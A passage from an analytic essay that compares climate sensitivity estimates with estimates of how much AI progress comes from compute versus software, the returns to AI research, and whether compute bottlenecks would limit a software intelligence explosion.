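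The two sides also disagree about which prior a Bayesian calculation should start from. Sherwood and Forest want the prior to reflect what a person actually expects. Lewis considers that unsound when the data are too weak to overwhelm the prior, and also warns that it can count evidence twice, because scientists base their expectations on much of the same evidence they then use to update them. Lewis uses a Jeffreys prior, which is derived from a mathematical rule instead of anyone's opinion. Lewis aims for calibration, meaning that 90% ranges should contain the true value about 90% of the time.

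Lewis's prior and corrected likelihoods each raised the estimate slightly, by about the same amount, so this disagreement explains none of the drop from 3.1 to 2.16°C.

Priors can still make a large difference, and combining three lines of evidence did not remove their influence. Using the warming record alone, Sherwood et al. got a median of 8.5°C from a uniform prior on sensitivity between 0 and 20°C. Lewis's prior gave 4.2°C from the same inputs, even after a correction that made high values more likely. The main calculation in the 2020 assessment instead used a uniform prior on each feedback. Switching to a uniform prior on sensitivity moved one limit of the range as much as dropping a line of evidence did. If the combined result roughly follows a bell curve in watts per degree, that switch changes the 66% range from 2.6–3.9°C to about 2.8–4.5°C.

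### Estimates since 2021

Newer studies have moved the estimate in both directions. James Hansen, whose early model gave the Charney committee its highest results, and his colleagues argued in 2023 for 4.8°C, with a 95% range of 3.6 to 6.0°C. They estimated that the last ice age was about 7°C colder than the present climate and that less forcing caused the cooling, and both changes raise the estimate. In the simple calculation, 7°C of cooling with the original forcing would give 3.3°C.

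In 2024, Vincent Cooper and colleagues reached a lower estimate by applying the pattern effect to the ice age. The northern ice sheets cooled regions far from the equator, where feedbacks amplify temperature changes most. The ice-age climate was therefore more sensitive than today's, and Sherwood et al. had adjusted in the wrong direction. With the correction, the combined evidence gave 2.9°C, with a 66% range of 2.4 to 3.5°C. Lewis points out that the same correction would lower both earlier ice-age estimates. Another open problem with ancient climates, according to Sherwood and Forest, is that fires and smoke before industrialisation may have caused larger forcings than anyone had allowed for.

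Testing individual climate models on the last ice age provides evidence against very high climate sensitivity. Sherwood and Forest describe a model with very high sensitivity that produced far too large a change in ancient climates. An improved version, with a sensitivity of 4°C, performed well. These results support an upper limit but do little to show whether the true value is nearer 2.5 or 4°C.

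Satellite measurements of Earth's energy imbalance suggest that climate sensitivity is in the middle or upper part of its range. The imbalance has grown faster than most models predicted. A planet with low sensitivity sheds more heat for each degree of warming, so its imbalance should grow more slowly. Gunnar Myhre and colleagues argued in 2025 that models with low sensitivity can't reproduce the part of the trend that comes from sunlight.

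In *Climate models with moderate climate sensitivity best simulate the magnitude of Earth's energy imbalance*, Bimpiri, Hocking and Mauritsen (2026) compared 30 models with satellite data for 2001–2025. Many models gain or lose as much as 4 watts per square metre through numerical faults, so the researchers first subtracted the imbalance each model showed in a simulation without human influence. Thirteen models then matched the average size of the observed imbalance, and those with sensitivities between 3 and 5°C fitted best. Most models still underestimated the trend in the imbalance, but their estimates fell just within the range of uncertainty.

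That result is an emergent constraint, so if the models share a fault in how they represent aerosols or the pattern of warming, the relation between imbalance and sensitivity may not hold for the real planet. Bimpiri and colleagues note that aerosol cooling has probably weakened over the past 20 years and that exchange of heat with the deep ocean can shift the imbalance by 0.2 watts for 15 years at a time. Sherwood and Forest had already warned that scientists know the present imbalance surprisingly well but don't know how to infer climate sensitivity from it.

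| Estimate | Central value | Range | Meaning of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC, 2013 | None | 1.5–4.5°C | At least 66% |
| Sherwood et al., 2020 | 3.1°C | 2.6–3.9°C | 66% |
| IPCC, 2021 | 3°C | 2.5–4°C | At least 66% |
| Lewis, 2022 | 2.16°C | 1.75–2.7°C | 66% |
| Hansen and colleagues, 2023 | 4.8°C | 3.6–6.0°C | 95% |
| Cooper and colleagues, 2024 | 2.9°C | 2.4–3.5°C | 66% |
| Bimpiri and colleagues, 2026 | None | 3–5°C | Models that fit best |

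The IPCC has not revised the narrower range since 2021. Sherwood and Forest judged in 2024 that it was still approximately right, but Sherwood had led the assessment they were judging. The critics don't agree on a replacement. Lewis's median is below the 90% range from 2020 and Hansen's central value is above it, even though both used much of the same evidence. They disagree mostly about inputs such as the cooling of the last ice age, and an interval of 2.6 to 3.9°C may understate the uncertainty in those inputs.

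The range from the robustness tests, 2.3 to 4.5°C, is the safer one to use. It is only about a quarter narrower than the 1979 range, and all of the narrowing is at the lower end, where Lewis's objection about the forcing is still unanswered.

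## How much AI progress comes from compute and from software

For years, AI developers have increased the compute used to train their largest models about 4.5-fold each year, while also improving their software. A software intelligence explosion would have to come from software improvements alone, so forecasters want to know how much of the past rate of progress would remain if compute stopped growing.

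### What a doubling of compute buys

The cleanest way to measure the effect of compute is to compare AI models that differ in nothing else. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, came close to this with two families of models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each family has several sizes that the developer trained in nearly the same way. They found that time horizon rises with training compute roughly as follows:

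time horizon = constant × compute^0.454

Economists call such an exponent an elasticity. At this elasticity, doubling compute lengthens the time horizon by 37%, and multiplying compute by ten makes the horizon 2.8 times as long. The fivefold gain from ten times the compute in the earlier comparison also included the effect of better software.

The formula fitted fairly well over a ten-thousandfold range of compute, but the largest models gained less than it predicted. One likely reason is that Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text, which left the largest model with too little data. Correcting for this closed only part of the gap, so doubling compute may lengthen the time horizons of frontier models by less than 37%. The sample is also small, with only two model families, and Whitfill and colleagues estimated many of the time horizons from scores on other tests.

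*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* is the paper behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts many tests on one scale. According to Tadepalli, it attributes 0.27 units of the index's yearly rise to compute and 0.30 to software. If compute grew 4.5-fold a year, or about 2.2 doublings, each doubling added as much to the index as about 2.6 months of overall progress. For time horizon, the equivalent figure was about three months.

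### How the yardstick changes the answer

Developers often measure prediction loss, which is how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Perplexity is the same measure on another scale. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that AI systems get most of their intelligence from learning to predict large amounts of data, and that other techniques mostly harness it. Kaplan (2026), his counterpart at Anthropic, replied two weeks later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He calls loss an excellent research tool but points out that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve science problems.

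Measuring only how much loss a doubling of compute removes would miss the entire capability gain from OpenAI's GPT-4o to o3. The two models had about the same loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026). GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than either but scored 137, less than o3, according to *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (极客慢生活, 2026), a Chinese commentary on Kaplan's post.

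In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated the size of this gap from 19 downloadable models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with equal loss, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best downloadable models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about half of the progress came without a reduction in loss. Some of that half still came from compute, which reinforcement learning and longer reasoning also use. Ivanov cautions that the result may not hold for the leading companies' private models.

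Time horizons have grown faster in recent years. Tadepalli cites estimates from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, that they doubled every 196 days over 2019–2025 (95% interval 162 to 223) and every 131 days since 2023 (107 to 161). *METR Time Horizons* gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months for models released since 2024, or roughly tenfold growth a year. But Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found no acceleration on one of its four measures, a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. Developers had not aimed their recent reinforcement learning at such conditions.

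Agreement between the other measures may be weak evidence. The forum post *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that people design benchmarks around the models of the day, so the acceleration in both the Epoch index and time horizons could be an artefact of that design. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that METR's staff have found the newest systems harder to assess.

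### When two inputs grow together

Suppose a laboratory releases one model a year, quadruples its training compute each time, and improves its software throughout.

| Year | Compute | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 |
| 1 | 4 | 110 |
| 2 | 16 | 120 |
| 3 | 64 | 130 |

Each doubling of compute may add 5 points while software adds nothing, or each doubling may add 2 points while software adds 6 points a year. Both explanations fit every row exactly, and ten more years of the same pattern would not show which is right. Their predictions differ only for models trained with more or less compute than the trend. If the laboratory trained a model in year 3 with only 16 units of compute, the first explanation predicts a score of 120 and the second predicts 126.

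Whitfill and colleagues used the Llama and Qwen families in place of that missing model. With the elasticity from those families, they could subtract the effect of compute from the growth in time horizons and call the rest software:

software growth = (time-horizon growth / elasticity) − compute growth

All three growth rates are logarithmic. The next table applies the formula to a time horizon that grows 3.5-fold a year while compute grows 4.5-fold.

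| Elasticity | Software gain per year | Share of progress from software |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 33-fold | 70% |
| 0.35 | 8-fold | 58% |
| 0.45 | 3.6-fold | 46% |
| 0.55 | 2.2-fold | 34% |
| 0.70 | 1.3-fold | 16% |
| 0.83 | None | 0% |

Every row of the table covers the same history. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that software gains were 3.5-fold a year (95% interval 1.9-fold to 37-fold). From that estimate, Tadepalli calculates that software accounts for 46% of the growth in time horizons (range 31 to 71%). The share is 52% on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The 46% is whatever remains after subtracting the contribution of training compute, so it also includes anything else that helped, such as letting models reason for longer when they run.

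Even if we knew exactly how much AI progress comes from software, we wouldn't know how much would continue without more compute. If software accounts for 46% of progress, halving the growth of compute would seem to slow progress by 27%. But in Whitfill and colleagues' model, software improvements come from experiments that also need compute, so progress slows by the full 50%, or by about 45% if human researchers also contribute. In their illustrative scenario, where OpenAI's compute grows more slowly from about 2028, AI systems reach a one-month time horizon in 2033 instead of 2029. Their main model assumes that compute is the bottleneck, which rules out a software intelligence explosion, so its results can't be evidence against one.

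A recent jump in OpenAI's progress raises the same difficulty. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that since February 2026 the logarithm of perplexity for OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times as fast as in 2022–2025. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated human research at about the same time. The post offers this not as established fact but as the default hypothesis against which other explanations, such as AI's growing role in research, should be judged. If it is right, compute and software jumped together, and we can't tell from the curve how much each contributed.

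### Estimates of efficiency progress

Algorithmic efficiency progress is the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues, estimated it from 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. The researchers fitted an equation that predicts a model's loss from its size, training data and date, and assumed that software improves at a steady percentage rate. They found the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months.

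That method is open to the confounding in the example above. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, adds that developers choose how much compute to use partly according to how good their methods are. If the data don't record the quality of the methods, the equation attributes some of their benefit to the wrong cause. Correcting for this might reduce the estimated total gain for the period from 22,000-fold to 2,200-fold, or from about 2.8-fold to 2.2-fold a year.

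*The Price of Progress* (2025), by Hans Gundlach and three co-authors, studied the cost of running AI models, which determines the size of an automated workforce. According to Tadepalli, it tracked the price of reaching a fixed score on a graduate-level science test with downloadable models. After removing hardware improvements of about 30% a year, it found that costs fell 3.22-fold a year. The data covered only a few models between April 2024 and November 2025. A fall in running costs doesn't always come from better ideas, because developers can also make a model cheaper to run by using more compute to train it.

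A third approach is to retrain old designs and compare them with new ones, as Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) did in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. The table shows all these results as yearly rates, along with a rate for image recognition from *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022).

| Evidence | Efficiency gain per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| 231 language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 1.8 to 6.3 (95%) |
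| Image recognition | 2.5-fold | 1.4 to 8 (95%) |
| Time horizons, after subtracting compute | 3.5-fold | 1.9 to 37 (95%) |
| Running costs, 2024–2025 | 3.2-fold | 1.5 to 6.8 (90%) |
| Retrained designs, all changes, 2012–2023 | 2.1-fold | Not given |
| Retrained designs, only changes that help equally at every scale | 1.09-fold | Not given |

The first five central estimates are close together, but the intervals are wide and the methods share weaknesses. Estimates can also depend more on the performance level chosen than on the method. In image recognition, the estimated halving time was 7.7 months for 60% accuracy and less than a month for 88%.

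### Retraining old designs

Gundlach and colleagues wanted to know which inventions had produced the 22,000-fold gain. They took a small transformer, the design behind today's language models, and replaced its modern components one at a time with older ones. Each time, they measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. All the modern changes together, including the switch from an older design called the LSTM to the transformer, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains gives a factor of 21.7, so the benefits overlapped.

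That left most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained. They then trained LSTMs, early-style transformers and modern transformers in a range of sizes. As compute increased, the modern transformer kept a constant lead over the early one, but the LSTM fell further behind. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to match a transformer at a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much at a more demanding level.

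Extending these curves to the training runs of 2023 gave a total gain of about 3,360-fold:

- 352-fold from replacing the LSTM with an early transformer
- 3.7-fold from a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of training data
- 2.6-fold from changes that help equally at every scale.

The figure of 2.6 is low because it leaves out the transformer, which was by far the largest improvement of the period.

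The 352 is much less certain than the 2.6. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters (adjustable numbers), and the study extrapolated its curves to a million times the compute at which they began. An earlier version of the study, which Tadepalli cites, gave a total of 6,930-fold, twice the revised total, but the same 2.6. Nobody has tuned LSTMs as thoroughly as transformers, so a better-tuned LSTM might have kept up for longer. The experiments also left out improvements in training data and everything after 2023, including the reasoning models that improved greatly without a lower loss.

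### Software gains at a fixed level of compute

A gain of 2.6-fold over eleven years is about 9% a year. How much software progress a laboratory makes without growing its compute depends on how much compute it has, so 9% is not a general rate. If Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolation is right, a laboratory that had owned a 2023-sized computer cluster all along would have gained the full 352-fold by adopting the transformer, while one with a tiny budget would have gained less than tenfold.

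Growth in compute after an invention still exaggerates measured software progress. Davidson (2026) illustrates this with invented numbers in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* A company trains a model with 10 units of compute in 2025 and another with 30 units in 2026. Its 2025 methods would have needed 100 units to match the 2026 model, so its software seems to have become 3.3 times as efficient. But if the company also trains a model with its 2026 methods and only 10 units, and its 2025 methods would need 25 units to match that model, then the efficiency gain at fixed compute is 2.5-fold.

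The correction is modest because compute only tripled between the two models. It could be very large over a decade in which compute grew enormously. Davidson guesses that companies compare their methods every few months. If so, their internal estimates would need little adjustment, but the companies have not published the data to check this.

Estimates of software progress also depend on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, in which only part of the model works on each piece of text. If developers train each one with more compute than the last, the models' efficiency relative to an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, but they remain twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer. The comparison with the LSTM therefore shows rapid software progress that the comparison with the ordinary transformer doesn't, although nobody invents anything new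 during the series.

When the value of software depends on compute, progress has no unique division between them. Consider these invented scores:

| | Old software | New software |
|---|---|---|
| Small compute | 10 | 12 |
| Large compute | 20 | 40 |

A laboratory that upgrades its software first gains 2 points from software and then 28 from compute, while one that buys the compute first gains 10 points from compute and then 20 from software. Because the split depends on the order, a figure such as 46% makes sense only in a model where better software multiplies the value of compute by the same factor at every scale, as Whitfill and colleagues assume.

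### Comparison with aerosols and how to separate the inputs

The effects of compute and software are hard to separate, like those of greenhouse gases and aerosols. But aerosols cancel part of the greenhouse warming, whereas compute and software both raise capability, so software's share of progress must lie between 0 and 100% as long as software didn't get worse. The rate of efficiency progress has no such upper limit, because the formula divides by an uncertain elasticity. This is why Whitfill and colleagues' interval reaches 37-fold. Dividing by a small net forcing similarly gives climate sensitivity its long upper tail.

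The AI problem is harder than the climate one in two ways. First, physicists can calculate greenhouse forcing from the way carbon dioxide absorbs radiation, without looking at the temperature record, but no theory predicts how much a doubling of compute lengthens a time horizon. Second, the energy-budget method can simply add the forcings together, but the benefits of compute and software can't simply be added because they depend on each other.

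Unlike climate scientists, AI researchers can run the missing experiment. Nobody can repeat the twentieth century without sulphur, but a company can train models using its old methods with new amounts of compute, and its new methods with old amounts. This would fill in all four cells of a table like the last one. However, training with obsolete methods at full scale would be expensive, and small tests can miss gains that appear only in large models. Davidson's calculation is cheaper because it needs only a smaller training run with the new methods and the company's existing performance curve for the old ones.

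Outsiders can't separate the effects of compute and software with public data. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* could not test whether software gains depend on scale, because its starting models did not cover a wide enough range of compute. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring companies to report their efficiency improvements. Those reports would be most useful if they stated the amount of compute and the older method used in each comparison. Slower growth in compute would also help separate the two inputs, just as the different paths of aerosols and greenhouse gases since the 1980s have helped separate their effects on climate.

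## Returns to AI research estimated from past data

An estimate of r requires both the speed of software progress and the growth of the research effort behind it. A doubling of efficiency suggests high returns if the number of researchers hardly changed, and low returns if that number grew tenfold.

### Dividing one growth rate by another

The simplest method divides the yearly growth in software efficiency by the yearly growth in research input. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, tried it on Stockfish, a free chess program whose developers measure how much each new version improves its playing strength. Running the program for twice as long raises its chess rating by about 99 points, so they counted every 99 points gained through better software as a doubling of efficiency. For research input, they used the number of tests that developers ran each day to check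 proposed changes. Between 2013 and 2024 efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%:

r ≈ 55% / 23% ≈ 2.4

That is far above 1, the threshold at which fully automated research would start to accelerate. But the division gives the right answer only if progress is keeping a steady pace. In the research model,

growth rate of efficiency = constant × (research input)^λ / (efficiency)^β

The growth rate of efficiency stays constant only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast, so λ times the growth rate of research input must equal β times the growth rate of efficiency. Then r, which is λ/β, equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of research input. If progress is slowing down, efficiency is growing faster than the research can sustain, so this ratio is higher than r.

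Erdil and colleagues therefore fitted the whole model to 255 measurements of Stockfish's efficiency. They allowed for random variation, including sudden jumps, because the program had improved abruptly in 2020 when its developers added a small neural network. They used maximum likelihood, which finds the values of λ and β that make the recorded history most probable, and got a λ of 0.39, a β of 0.48 and an r of 0.83 (standard error 0.15). With these values, 23% more testing each year can sustain efficiency growth of only about 19% a year, so the observed 55% was temporary and the simple ratio was almost three times too high.

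Even a long record may not be enough to estimate λ and β separately, which AI forecasters need to do because the speed of an acceleration depends on the difference between them. For the US economy, Erdil and colleagues had 66 years of data on productivity and the number of researchers, and estimated r at about 0.25. But the two series rose so closely together that the 66 years gave only about as much information for separating λ from β as three independent observations would. Erdil and colleagues could not even rule out that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity.

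### The published estimates

For other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had only an average growth rate over several years. In computer vision, for example, efficiency doubled every nine months between 2012 and 2022. They measured research input by counting the authors who published in each field, and combined the two growth rates with a deliberately vague prior. The prior's 90% range for r was 0.03 to 37, and a single data point narrowed it to 0.8 to 2.4 for computer vision.

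Anson Ho, one of the three researchers, and Parker Whitfill applied the same method to language models in 2025 and repeated it for two of the earlier fields. Chan and colleagues took their λ of 1.40 and β of 1.01 from this work. Ho and Whitfill also estimated r separately from OpenAI's growth after late 2022. Each year, OpenAI's compute spending grew about 3.7-fold and its staff 2.3-fold, while the training efficiency of language models grew about 3-fold. They guessed that compute makes up two thirds of research spending and weighted the inputs accordingly, which gives about 0.96.

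Two other estimates rely more on judgment. Eth and Davidson gave a range of 1 to 4 in 2025. Later that year, Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, by Davidson and a co-author, gave 1.2 after adjusting the computer-vision figure for conditions after full automation.

| Source | Field | Data | Method | r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | Running efficiency, tests | Maximum likelihood | 0.83 | 0.6–1.1 |
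| Erdil and colleagues | Computer vision | Training efficiency, authors | Bayesian, one data point | 1.44 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | Practice needed, authors | Bayesian, one data point | 1.58 | 0.5–3.7 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Logic solvers | Running efficiency, authors | Bayesian, one data point | 3.54 | 1.3–6.9 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Linear programming | Running efficiency, authors | Bayesian, one data point | 1.08 | 0.2–3.1 |
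| Eth and Davidson | AI software | Earlier estimates | Judgment | None | 1–4 |
| Forethought | AI software after automation | Adjusted vision estimate | Judgment | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | Training efficiency, authors | Bayesian, one data point | 1.89 | 1.1–3.2 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | Training efficiency, authors | Bayesian, one data point | 1.26 | 0.7–2.1 |
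| Ho and Whitfill | Reinforcement learning | Practice needed, authors | Bayesian, one data point | 1.2–1.9 | 0.4–2.7 |
| Ho and Whitfill | OpenAI, 2022–2025 | Training efficiency, staff and compute | Ratio of growth rates | 0.96 | None |

The statistical ranges are 90% intervals. The one for chess assumes that the errors follow a bell curve.

The ranges have not narrowed much since 2024. For computer vision, the top of the 90% range was 2.9 times the bottom in both studies, and for reinforcement learning that ratio fell from 8 to 7. Forethought's range, which is meant to describe automated AI research itself, spans a factor of 9.

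Some entries also have weaker support than their intervals suggest. The highest r in the table, for logic solvers, depends on an efficiency growth rate that nobody measured directly. A study found that better software contributed at least as much as better hardware, so Erdil and colleagues assumed that software efficiency doubled every two years, as hardware did under Moore's law.

### What should count as better software

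Depending on the field, the studies in the table measure reductions in the computing time needed to play chess at a given level, the compute needed to train a vision model, or the practice a reinforcement-learning system needs to learn a task. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* cautions that neither training efficiency nor the amount of practice exactly matches the quantity in the feedback model.

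Automated research speeds up when its workforce grows or improves, so the most useful measure of software quality is how much research a fixed stock of computers can do. Gains in running efficiency fit this measure directly because they let the same computers run more copies of an AI. Gains in training efficiency can instead make each AI more capable, so Forethought converts them into an equivalent number of extra copies. If more capable AIs speed up research as much as twice as many copies would, Forethought counts software quality as having doubled.

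This is the right measure in principle, but the conversion rate is very uncertain. Forethought cites small machine-learning experiments suggesting that a doubling of training efficiency is worth about 1.7 doublings of the workforce, and studies of human productivity suggesting 2.5. It uses 2, which doubles r. If Forethought is right, estimates based on training efficiency are too low. We might expect them to be too low because, according to Chan and colleagues, even a huge number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius. But if a doubling of training efficiency were worth only 0.6 doublings of the workforce, Ho and Whitfill's r for computer vision would fall from 1.26 to about 0.8.

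### Errors in the data

Using author counts to measure research effort can bias estimates of r in either direction. In computer vision, the number of authors doubled about every 13 months while efficiency doubled every nine, so the simple ratio of growth rates is 1.45. The ratio would be 2 if research effort actually doubled every 18 months, and 0.9 if it doubled every eight.

The number of authors in a young field can grow very quickly because it starts so low. But some of the field's progress comes from older fields that grow more slowly. Language models, for example, use residual connections, a technique from computer vision. Leaving out the older fields exaggerates the growth in research effort and makes r too low. Newcomers may also be less productive than the field's first researchers, which would bias r in the same direction. However, if researchers also had more compute for experiments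 each year, some of the progress attributed to them came from the extra compute, and r for labour is too high. Growth in training compute has a similar effect, because some inventions only help in large models.

Most estimates also leave out progress from methods used after a model's initial training, such as reinforcement learning and better tools. This makes the estimates of r too low, perhaps by a lot, since those methods produced much of the recent gain in capability. Their future contribution is less certain, because returns may diminish quickly unless the underlying model also improves.

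A single average growth rate hides whether progress was speeding up or slowing down. Accounting for that change reduced the estimate for chess from 2.4 to 0.83. For fields with one data point, Erdil and colleagues had to use the simple ratio to set part of their prior, and for computer vision their estimate of 1.44 is almost the same as the ratio, 1.45. If the ratio overstated r by the same factor for vision as for chess, the true value would be about 0.5. There is no particular reason to expect the same error, but the 90% interval of 0.8 to 2.4 excludes that value.

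The last problem is that the estimates are fitted to slow growth, whereas automation could quickly multiply a laboratory's workforce a thousandfold. With a λ of 1.4, a thousandfold larger workforce would make progress almost 16,000 times as fast. With the λ of 0.6 that Forethought uses, the factor would be 63, before allowing for limited compute. Neither figure is based on an observed expansion of that size. Some research has to happen in sequence, so a model fitted to slow growth probably overstates the benefit of suddenly adding researchers. The effective r would then be lower than the historical one, at least at first.

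### Correcting the estimates by judgment

Forethought tries to correct for most of these errors one at a time:

| Adjustment | r after the adjustment |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate from computer vision | 1.4 |
| Better training also makes AIs more capable | 2.8 |
| Progress after initial training | 4 |
| No growth in compute for experiments | 3 |
| No larger hardware for which to invent new methods | 1.7 |
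| Returns diminish as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

In the fifth row, Forethought multiplied r by 9/16 on the basis of a single comparison. Epoch AI had found that efficiency in image recognition doubled every nine months, while OpenAI had found that it doubled every 16 months when measured at a fixed level of performance, which leaves out methods that only help at larger scales. For the last row, Forethought assumed that software could still become about 10 billion times more efficient and that r would fall steadily to zero as it did.

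The final figure is close enough to 1 that changing one adjustment can move it across the threshold. Removing the factor of 1.45 for progress after initial training lowers it to 0.8. Using 1.7 instead of 2 for the value of more capable AIs lowers it to 1.0, and using 2.5 raises it to 1.5. Forethought's range of 0.4 to 3.6 runs from a third of its median to three times its median, with probability spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. That gives r a 58% chance of exceeding 1, but this percentage reflects the chosen median and width as much as any data.

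Forethought calls the work a back-of-the-envelope calculation and puts little faith in its exact numbers. A commenter on the forum version, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, still worried that the formal presentation would make the estimates look like evidence that constrains the forecast. The objection applies more to the final distribution than to the list of adjustments. The list shows which guesses matter, and a reader who disagrees with one can replace it and recalculate r.

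### Whether r is above 1

Seven of the nine statistical estimates of r in the table are above 1. For language models, the most relevant field, the entire 90% interval is above 1. Software also seems to have much higher returns than research in the economy as a whole, where r is about 0.3. The estimates leave out progress after initial training and most of the benefit of having smarter researchers, and including either would raise r. Chan and colleagues conclude that diminishing returns would probably not prevent an intelligence explosion, though they stress that the data are limited.

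However, all seven estimates above 1 measure research by counting authors, while the two below 1, for chess and OpenAI, use inputs that include computing. The chess input, Stockfish's tests, measures computer use at least as much as programmers' work, and compute has two thirds of the weight in the OpenAI calculation. This pattern proves little because the two cases differ from the others in many ways, but it would be expected if growing compute had produced some of the progress that the other estimates attribute to people.

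The OpenAI figure of 0.96 also reflects staff and compute growing together, whereas in a software intelligence explosion only labour grows. If labour accounts for a third of the research input, as Ho and Whitfill assumed, its share of the 0.96 is about 0.3. Dividing their other estimates by three would put them all below 1 too. Whether that is justified depends on how well extra researchers can make up for a fixed supply of compute, which can't be inferred from historical growth rates.

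Epoch AI gives most weight to chess, which has the best data, and concludes that the evidence for a software-driven explosion is not strong. But the chess estimate doesn't show that r is below 1 either, because its interval runs from about 0.6 to 1.1 and a chess program may be a poor guide to AI research. The data are good evidence that returns to software research can be high. But they are too weak to show whether r would be above or below 1 for automated AI research, because the plausible corrections are larger than the distance between most of the estimates and 1.

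### Separate fields and separate lines of evidence

The 2020 climate assessment multiplied likelihoods from three kinds of evidence because all three concerned the same quantity, Earth's climate sensitivity. The next table combines the estimates of r in the same way, as if they were independent measurements of one number with percentage errors that follow a bell curve.

| Estimates combined | r | 90% range |
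|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill's for vision and language models | 1.5 | 1.05–2.2 |
| The same two, plus chess | 1.04 | 0.8–1.3 |

The first combination seems to show that automated research would accelerate, and the second puts r almost exactly at the threshold. Both ranges are much too narrow for automated AI research, because chess programs, image recognition and language models can each have a different r, so even a perfect measurement for chess would not determine the value for language models. Sherwood et al. could adjust their ice-age estimate to present conditions, but nobody has a comparable way to adjust r from one field of software to another.

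The estimates are not independent either. Ho worked on both sets of statistical estimates, which use the same database of authors and much the same method, and Forethought's calculation starts from one of them. If author counts exaggerate the growth of research effort in every field, all seven estimates above 1 share that error, and their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates how much each gain in AI capability raises the productivity of AI research now, while people still do part of the work. In its model, progress would accelerate without further growth in human labour or compute if one extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raised research productivity by at least 15%. Using reports of how much AI helps engineers, the paper estimates that the figure has been about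 9% since coding agents appeared and is rising. A figure below the threshold doesn't imply that r is below 1, because r describes research after full automation. The comparison also isn't fully independent of the historical estimates, because the threshold depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

Cunningham and colleagues list data that AI companies could publish without revealing much about their methods, including how fast each company's algorithmic efficiency is growing and how it divides research spending between people, data, experiments and running AI systems. Researchers could then estimate r for one company from its staff and compute records, and compare that with how much its own AI systems speed up its research. This would give two estimates of returns for the same company, as the ice-age and Pliocene studies gave two estimates for the same climate.

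## Whether research can speed up without more compute

Researchers need compute to test their ideas, and the historical estimates of r do not show how far extra research labour could make up for a fixed supply of it.

### Replacing compute with labour

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one research input can replace another. Economists often combine two inputs as follows:

research effort = (s × compute^ρ + (1 − s) × labour^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

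Here s is compute's share of research spending at the start, when labour and compute both equal 1. The next table sets s to two thirds, as Ho and Whitfill did for OpenAI, and increases labour while compute stays at 1.

| σ | Research effort with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times the labour | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 2.2 | 10 | None |
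| 2.6 | 3.2 | 175 | None |

Nearly all the new researchers are waiting for compute when σ is near zero, but when σ is well above 1, they can make up for the shortage by choosing experiments more carefully or learning more from small ones.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out when software progress could keep accelerating on fixed compute. If σ is above 1, r must exceed 1, the familiar condition. If σ is 1, r multiplied by labour's share of research effort must exceed 1, so r must exceed 3 if that share is one third. If σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, and progress can accelerate indefinitely only if β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. They find that implausible, because human researchers could then have caused an explosion without help from AI.

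Human labour can also be the scarce input. Tadepalli proves that as long as people still do some of the research tasks, and tasks are hard to substitute for one another, there is a limit to how much even unlimited compute can raise research capacity. If AI does 90% of the tasks and the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.5, the limit is 100 times the capacity of the human staff alone. If σ is near zero, the limit is about ten times that capacity.

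### Two estimates from the same spending

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu examined how four companies divided their research spending between people and compute: DeepMind (2014–2024), OpenAI (2016–2024), Anthropic (2022–2024) and DeepSeek (2023–2024). If compute becomes cheaper relative to wages and a company responds by buying much more compute per employee, the two inputs are probably good substitutes. For a company that minimises its costs,

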